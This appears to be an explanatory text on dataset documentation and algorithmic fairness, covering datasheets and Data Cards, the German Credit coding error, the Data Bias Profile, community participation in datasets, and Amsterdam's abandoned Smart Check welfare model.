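In one case, detailed documentation questions led a team at Google to rethink how its dataset recorded gender. The team had noticed that some models relied on names to guess a person's gender, and that earlier datasets had too few names from outside America, so it built a more varied test set from Wikipedia biographies. It accepted country as a proxy for geographic background, but had to infer gender from the text. While the team was preparing the Data Card, experts pointed out that gender was hard to establish from these biographies. The team settled on "perceived gender", defined by gendered words in the text, and explained why the set left out non-binary people. The documentation took about 20 hours, and rethinking the design lengthened the project.

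### German Credit, where the answer existed and few people saw it

Documentation can also fail after someone has found the correct information. German Credit is a table of 1,000 loans from the 1970s that researchers use to test whether models are fair. In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) examined 558 articles on fairness published between 2014 and mid-2021. German Credit appeared in 35 of them, behind only Adult (118) and COMPAS (81).

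One column combines marital status and sex in a single code. Anyone who relied on the published list of codes would conclude that the table contained 310 women, all with code 2, and 690 men. In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping compared the data with older German sources and found that the list was wrong.

| Code | People | Published meaning | Corrected meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Divorced or separated men | Divorced or separated men |
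| 2 | 310 | Divorced, separated or married women | Women who are not single, and single men |
| 3 | 548 | Single men | Married or widowed men |
| 4 | 92 | Married or widowed men | Single women |

Code 2 mixes women with men, and no other column separates them, so nobody can recover the sex of almost a third of the borrowers. The 92 single women had previously been counted as men.

Fabris and colleagues list eight papers from 2020 and 2021 that still used sex as the protected attribute. The methods in those papers may be sound, but their results on this dataset are not evidence about women and men. A method that equalised loan approvals between the supposed sexes would have equalised them between a group containing both sexes and everyone else. The error may also affect Sonna and Grastien's example of Yahya, whose explanation fitted only men because the data seemed to contain no single women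 who wanted a car loan. If the example uses the published codes, those women may have been in the data but listed as married men.

A datasheet probably wouldn't have prevented this if its author had copied the published codes. When asked whether the data identified subpopulations, the author would have answered "yes, by sex", with exact numbers. A question about how the makers had checked each column would have been more likely to prevent it.

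After 2019 a correction existed, but researchers overlooked it. Fabris and colleagues call this problem "sparsity", as opposed to "opacity", where the information is missing or poor. They found a similar case in face recognition. The creators of one dataset presented it as only the second for face analysis to record race, when at least four others already did.

Fabris and colleagues responded by writing datasheets and Nutrition Labels for the three most popular datasets, and short summaries for more than 200 others. This documentation helps people who look for it, but someone who downloads German Credit from an old link may never see it. A warning in the download itself, like the one scikit-learn added to its Boston housing data, would probably work better. Some researchers have switched to a corrected version of German Credit. Ceccon and colleagues, including Alessandro Fabris, used it to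 study age and left out the column that contains sex.

### Adding numbers to the form

Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that documentation should include a short numerical summary, which they call a Data Bias Profile. It has three parts:

- **Representation difference** is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share. For the lender, that is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.
- **Proxy strength** is 0.85 if the lender's only input is district.
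- **Separation difference** is meant to detect label bias. It measures whether a model finds it easier to tell good outcomes from bad ones when the good outcomes belong to the advantaged group.

To calculate the separation difference, an analyst trains a model on the recorded outcomes and averages two differences in how it ranks borrowers. The first, across groups, is how often the model ranks a group A borrower who repaid above a group B borrower who defaulted, minus how often it ranks a group B borrower who repaid above a group A borrower who defaulted. The second, within groups, is how well the model ranks members of group A among themselves, minus how well it ranks members of group B among themselves.

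In the lending example, 90 per cent of group A's repayers live outside district N, and 80 per cent of group B's defaulters live inside it. Counting ties as half, the model ranks a group A repayer above a group B defaulter 85 per cent of the time, but ranks a group B repayer above a group A defaulter only 15 per cent of the time. The difference across groups is therefore 0.70. The difference within groups is zero, because district doesn't predict default within either group. The separation difference is 0.35.

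That looks like a sign of label bias, even though the example assumed that the records were correct. If half of group B's recorded defaults were instead clerical errors, the table and the 0.35 would be the same. Ceccon and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to distinguish corrupted data from data that accurately reflect a difference between groups. A lender can use the number to decide where to investigate, but would have to check the defaults themselves to find out what happened.

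Ceccon and colleagues tested the profile by adding one fault at a time to their seven datasets. In nearly every case the measure for that fault rose and the other two stayed roughly level, though the separation difference barely moved for COMPAS. They also used the profile to predict when deleting a column would help. Proxies were strong in Adult when it was split by marital status, and removing the most revealing column greatly reduced the gaps between groups. In Folktables, where proxies were weak, removal made almost no difference. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only two datasets.

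The profile comes with no thresholds, so it can show that one dataset has stronger proxies than another but not that either is acceptable. It handles only two groups at a time. It also requires data on the protected attribute, which many lenders don't have, and those data must be accurate. The sex data in German Credit are unreliable, so a profile of that dataset by sex would have looked precise but meant very little.

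### Do people use the answers?

The most direct evidence comes from Karen Boyd (2021), in *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*. Boyd gave 23 engineers a deliberately problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud while they used it to solve a problem. Eleven of them also had a datasheet. They consulted it, and mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. The study was small, and the engineers knew that someone was listening. A researcher had also prepared the datasheet carefully, whereas many datasets come with much worse documentation.

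Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou analysed 7,433 dataset cards from Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets, in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024). Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86 per cent had cards with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9 per cent of datasets that nobody had downloaded. People mostly use the well-documented datasets, but the section on considerations for using the data, where a warning about a proxy would normally go, had the least text. Filling in every section also doesn't guarantee that the information is correct.

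Pushkarna and colleagues worked with 12 teams at a large technology company on 22 Data Cards and watched people fill in the forms. Makers often copied a finished card for a similar dataset instead of starting from the blank template, which saved time but carried over mistakes. They also deleted questions that seemed irrelevant to their own data, so anyone who copied the card later never saw those questions. If the lender copied a card from a company that had deleted the question about inferred attributes, it might never think about district.

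Readers sometimes noticed what the makers had not explained. One team had labelled the apparent age of people in photographs, and its card showed that nearly 40 per cent of the labels were "unknown". Reviewers asked whether this was acceptable. Such figures turned out to be fairly typical, and many of the people were tiny, with 30 per cent of the marked areas covering less than 1 per cent of the picture. The team then added a section to explain this.

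Pushkarna and colleagues, who developed Data Cards at Google, describe their evidence as qualitative and anecdotal, but it suggests that a form is more useful when someone outside the team reads it and can ask questions. None of these studies measured whether documentation led anyone to remove a proxy or changed how a model treated people.

### Box-ticking and cover for bad data

Critics worry that forms turn into box-ticking. Gebru and colleagues anticipated this concern, and say that their questions are not a checklist, that the wording discourages yes-or-no answers, and that nobody should automate the process, because its main purpose is to make people reflect. But the wording only partly discourages such answers. Many of the questions begin with "Does the dataset" or "Is there", and ask for a description only if the answer is yes. A lender that answers "no" to the question about sensitive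 data doesn't have to describe anything further.

Pushkarna and colleagues saw dataset makers write "N/A" when they were unsure of an answer. That hides whether the question doesn't apply, nobody knows the answer, or the company won't give it. A form could offer these as separate choices. "We have not tested whether branch reveals group" is uncomfortable to write, but the insurer then knows to run the test. Teams that completed several cards got better at describing what they didn't know.

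A more serious worry is that a tidy form makes bad data look respectable, and so creates the assumption of neutrality that Chmielinski and colleagues wanted to dispel. They call this "ethics-wash" and count it as a failure of the Label. In 2020 they thought it impossible with the version they had then but possible with later ones. The risk has probably grown, since an online tool now lets dataset owners produce Labels themselves. The Data Nutrition Project also offers to help companies make certified Labels for private datasets, which outsiders can't inspect, and presents this partly as a way to build public trust. Its certification may be rigorous, but readers should know who paid for it. Holland and colleagues sensibly suggested in 2018 that each Label state who made it and how they are connected to the dataset.

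Honest answers can also be used against the people who give them. If the lender writes that district has a proxy strength of 0.85 and then uses it anyway, a refused applicant's lawyer will want that page as evidence. Participants in Pushkarna and colleagues' workshops raised this problem and asked for disclosure that doesn't leave makers "vulnerable beyond reason". As long as the forms are voluntary, the companies with the worst proxies have the most reason to give vague answers.

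American food companies can't avoid the problem by leaving the panel off, because Congress made it compulsory for many foods in 1990. Holland and colleagues cite surveys in which more than 80 per cent of consumers said they looked at it, and about a third said they had stopped buying a food because of it. These figures are self-reported, but the comparison is still useful, because a laboratory can test a tin of soup for salt, and an auditor with access to the lender's data could likewise recalculate the 0.85. The reason for choosing ninety days is harder to verify, because the auditor would need the minutes of the meeting or someone who was there.

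## What does asking about community involvement add?

The makers of a dataset write its documentation, but sometimes only the people in the data know why a column misleads. The lender's analyst can calculate that group B leaves the "employer" box empty more often than group A, and a borrower who works shifts for three companies can explain that the form has room for only one. Residents could point out that a railway divides district N into two neighbourhoods with very different rents. If some addresses in the table begin with "care of", a neighbour could tell the analyst, who sees only a formatting detail, that almost everyone who writes this lives in a hostel for refugees.

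A correlation table can confirm some of these suggestions, but only if the data include the right columns. Andrus and Villeneuve recount that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, US health officials asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms. State and local bodies often left it out, which hid how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino people were.

### Being told, being asked and being able to refuse

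A company can say it "involved the community" after anything from posting a leaflet to giving residents a veto. It may only inform people of its plans, or it may ask for their opinions but make the decisions itself. People who help design a dataset make some of the decisions, such as which columns to include. People who can refuse have the most power, because they can stop the collection of data or a particular use of it.

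Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, analysed 80 papers that described their approach as participatory and interviewed 12 of the researchers who wrote them. In most projects, the researchers consulted people about particular settings and kept the main decisions for themselves. They often wanted to hand over more power but lacked the time or money. Some relied on what Delgado and colleagues call "proxies for participation", people or algorithms that stood in for the community.

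A documentation form could separate these cases with five questions:

1. Who took part, and who chose them?
2. When did they take part? Before training, they could still change the columns and the label.
3. What did they get paid?
4. What changed because of them?
5. Who could have stopped the work?

A lender could truthfully write "we engaged with the community" after showing a finished model to six loyal customers and changing nothing. It would find it harder to give impressive answers to the fourth and fifth questions.

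### Data statements and the CARE principles

In 2018, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed the data statement, a form for describing language data. It is meant to help users judge how far results will generalise and what biases a system built on the data might have. They took the idea from medical and social research, where papers describe the participants. A data statement therefore covers the demographics of the speakers whose words are in the data and of the annotators who labelled them. A datasheet covers data of any kind and pays less attention to who was speaking.

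In *Data Statements*, McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024) describe how they revised the form after an online workshop where 38 practitioners from 16 countries drafted statements for 29 datasets. Participants interviewed one another about their data, which drew out useful detail. Their views on which facts about a speaker were sensitive varied with where they worked. The new version has 15 elements instead of nine, with additions such as limitations and ethical review.

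But most of the practitioners were people who build language datasets, not people whose words are included in them. None of the 15 headings covers whether the speakers helped make decisions about the dataset. A statement could record that every speaker was a Yoruba woman over 60 without recording whether any of them helped decide what the data were for.

The CARE principles for Indigenous data address who makes decisions about the data. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, published them in 2019. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Roughly, data about an Indigenous people should benefit that people, who should have authority over how others collect and use it. Anyone who works with the data has to be able to show how they support the people concerned, and should put that people's rights and wellbeing first.

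The emphasis on a whole people matters because individual consent does not always protect a group from shared harm. Suppose the lender publishes default rates by area, and one area is a reservation. The published data name nobody, and every borrower signed a consent form. The figure could still make loans more expensive for everyone on the reservation, including people who never borrowed and never signed a form. Under CARE, the community would have a say in whether the lender published the figure. However, the principles are not law in themselves, and a lender could ignore them unless a contract or statute required it to follow them.

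### Masakhane's translators

Communities can also build datasets themselves. Masakhane is a network of people who work on machine translation for African languages. According to *Masakhane* (2020), an early paper from the project, it began in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning event, and one of its aims is to help preserve languages. The year before, only five of the 2,695 affiliations at five major language-technology conferences were with African institutions.

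In *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*, Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020) report that more than 400 people from at least 20 countries joined their group within about a year. Members needed no qualifications and voted on meeting agendas. Nigerian members translated their own writing into Yoruba and Igbo. A Namibian member met Damara speakers to collect phrases about traditional clothing, songs and prayers. A translator at South Africa's parliament helped the group get multilingual records that were public but hard to access. Members also chose the languages they cared about and published 46 benchmarks, mostly for translation from English into 39 African languages.

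Most of the models learned from a collection of religious texts, and the usual automatic test used more text from the same collection. Eleven volunteers then corrected translations of other material, often with help from family or friends. They covered 707 translations in nine languages in ten days. The table shows some of the scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a reference, from 0 to 100. In the last column, the reference is the volunteers' corrected version of a survey about Covid-19.

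| Language | Automatic test, religious text | Volunteers' corrections, Covid survey |
|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 22.3 | 0.3 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 23.3 | 3.0 |
| Igbo | 34.9 | 11.9 |
| Yoruba | 38.6 | 85.9 |

The volunteers had to replace almost everything the Dendi model produced, even though its automatic scores were nearly as good as the Pidgin model's and not drastically lower than the Igbo model's. Some of the drop in quality comes from the change of subject, since religious texts contain few medical terms. The corrections also depend on who made them, and two people who corrected the same Hausa translations agreed only modestly.

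The Igbo and Yoruba models had almost the same amount of training data and similar automatic scores, but the Yoruba model did far better on the survey. Nekoto and colleagues attribute this to the many dialects of Igbo. The training data mixed these dialects, while the volunteer had to choose one. The dataset used a single language code for all of them, and it took an Igbo speaker to explain what the code covered.

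### WinoQueer's survey

Before building *WinoQueer*, a test of language models for harmful stereotypes, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 295 LGBTQ+ adults about which stereotypes had harmed them personally. Earlier tests often treated being LGBTQ+ as a single yes-or-no attribute, or assumed that every subgroup faced the same stereotypes. The researchers drew 182 phrases from the survey answers and turned them into 45,540 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair applies a stereotype to an LGBTQ+ identity, and the other applies it to straight or cisgender (not transgender) people. One such stereotype is that transgender people "are faking their identity".

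A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it rates the first sentence as more likely, so 50 means no preference. Twenty models averaged 66.5. One version of GPT-2 scored a fairly mild 55.8 overall, but 97.3 on sentences about asexual people and 27.2 on those about transgender people, a difference that a test with one category for everybody would have missed. The models are small and old by current standards, so their scores are a poor guide to today's systems.

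Felkner and colleagues then trained 16 of the models further, once on news articles about LGBTQ+ issues and once on tweets, with about 4.1 million sentences in each set. The average score fell from 66.5 to 57.2 with the news and to 49.5 with the tweets. They see this as evidence that a community's own words are especially useful for reducing bias.

The 49.5 figure is easy to overinterpret because eight of the 16 models scored above 50 and eight scored below it. Models score below 50 when they apply the stereotypes more often to straight or cisgender people. Felkner and colleagues admit that nobody has defined what a score below 50 means. They also selected tweets by topic and hashtag, not by author, so some of the writers were probably outside the community. News and tweets also differ in style, which could explain part of the gap.

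The survey's respondents were mostly American, and all were English-speaking adults. It included too few older people and too few Black, Hispanic and Native American people, so the test may omit stereotypes that mainly affect these groups.

Reading hundreds of survey answers takes time, and a later project tested whether a language model could do it. *GPT is Not an Annotator* (2024) used the same method with a survey of the Jewish community, then had GPT-3.5 instead of human readers extract the harmful phrases from both surveys. Everything else in the tests stayed the same, so any difference in the results came from the extraction. The paper concludes that the human readers were necessary. Newer models would probably extract the phrases better, but someone would still have to survey the community.

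### Amsterdam designs a welfare check

Neither project had to persuade an institution to give up something it wanted, but this was necessary with Smart Check, a model Amsterdam planned to use to screen welfare applications. The city later gave journalists the model and its test results. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the case, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the technical analysis.

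Caseworkers in Amsterdam send suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more errors among them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

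Smart Check calculated a risk score from 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The designers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. They left out gender and nationality, as well as likely proxies such as postcodes. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the public Dutch Algorithm Register, one employee would check each flagged application before a full investigation, and another would make the final decision.

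The training data were about 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city admitted that staff had to use their own judgement when applying this label. The label was thus a target proxy for real errors in applications, and could easily have label bias.

### The welfare recipients' objections

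In late 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, a group of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council wanted to know, "Is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" Two more meetings did not reassure the members.

In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to the research site openresearch.amsterdam, it objected to the use of year of birth as a risk factor, the amount of personal data, and the lack of democratic control. It also called the model disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables but continued the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the later pilot, thought there was "too much emotion" in the council for it ever to approve.

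Judged by the five questions, this was consultation. The city asked the right people fairly early and changed some columns because of their advice, but these advisers could not stop the work and had little influence over its purpose. Van der Vliet and other advocates would have preferred the city to deal with rising living costs, constant paperwork and officials' distrust of claimants. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied, an idea the city would not have got from any test for bias.

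### Correcting the model

Tests in May 2022 showed that leaving out nationality had not made the model fair to people of different nationalities. The table shows Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
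| Share wrongly flagged among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth suggests the opposite. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

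To correct the model, the team changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, the team gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse for the other cases. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged similar shares of both groups.

However, this also widened the gap in the fourth measure and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. De Zwart warned that the model could still treat migrant women unfairly even if migrants as a whole did no worse than others. The team could have tested for that, but each further combination of groups would have left fewer people to test.

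### The pilot and the decision to stop

Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications in a pilot in the spring and summer of 2023. It flagged more people than the old process. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others. With so few applications, chance could explain some of this.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was probably too low, because the training data contained a far higher share of suspicious cases than real life. A higher cut-off would have flagged fewer people, but the low cut-off does not obviously explain why the nationality bias switched direction.

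Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. The Pulitzer Center article reports that it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look. openresearch.amsterdam says it seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' figures came from the city, which could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. The model also replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the two were not compared on the same applications. On either account, the city could not rule out discrimination.

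In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project for that reason. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions its own tests had found biased. Van der Vliet was not surprised by that finding either, and said her group had always called the old process discriminatory.

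The Participation Council clearly changed the model's inputs, but it is less clear whether that made the model fairer, because the published comparisons cover the model before and after the city reweighted the cases, not with and without the columns the council disliked. The council's influence on the final decision is also uncertain. The city continued for 20 months after receiving the advice to stop, and by then Groot Wassink also had the pilot results and a recommendation from de Zwart. But the council's members had warned of discrimination two months before the tests of May 2022 found it.

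### Unpaid work, decoration and who speaks for whom

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn against "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses the language of participation to make an exploitative project look fair. They point out that people already do a great deal of unpaid work for machine learning. ImageNet's creators used photographers' pictures without asking them, and web users label images when they prove they are not robots. Consultation can also be superficial. Some cities require workshops before they approve a building project, but the experts who run them may ignore what residents say.

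Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent, let people opt out and pay those who take part. They also argue that participation can serve justice only as a genuine, long-term partnership, not a short consultation. This is expensive, especially for companies that want to sell one product everywhere, because a panel in Amsterdam can't explain what a data column means in Lagos. Panel members who need the money may also become reluctant to object. A lender could reduce that risk by paying them the same fee whatever they advise.

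A few people may also be unable to speak for a whole community. Fifteen council members could not represent all of Amsterdam's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients, some of whom might have preferred a model to a suspicious caseworker. This matters less when participants supply facts that can be checked. A borrower doesn't have to be typical to tell a lender that "care of" addresses belong to a hostel. But a panel that can veto a dataset needs a much stronger claim to represent everyone else. Leaving the decision to the company doesn't avoid the problem either. Andrus and Villeneuve warn that communities can then lose the ability to define what counts as unfair treatment.

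Amsterdam's city government abolished the Participation Council in January 2024 after an evaluation found that the system was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Under the *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025), the city executive appoints the six to twelve members of the replacement council. Members can claim limited expenses, and former members of the old council cannot join. The new council can advise on the city's plans without being asked, and the city must give it information and staff support. The executive must consider any advice that arrives on time, but it can still go ahead with a model that every member opposes.
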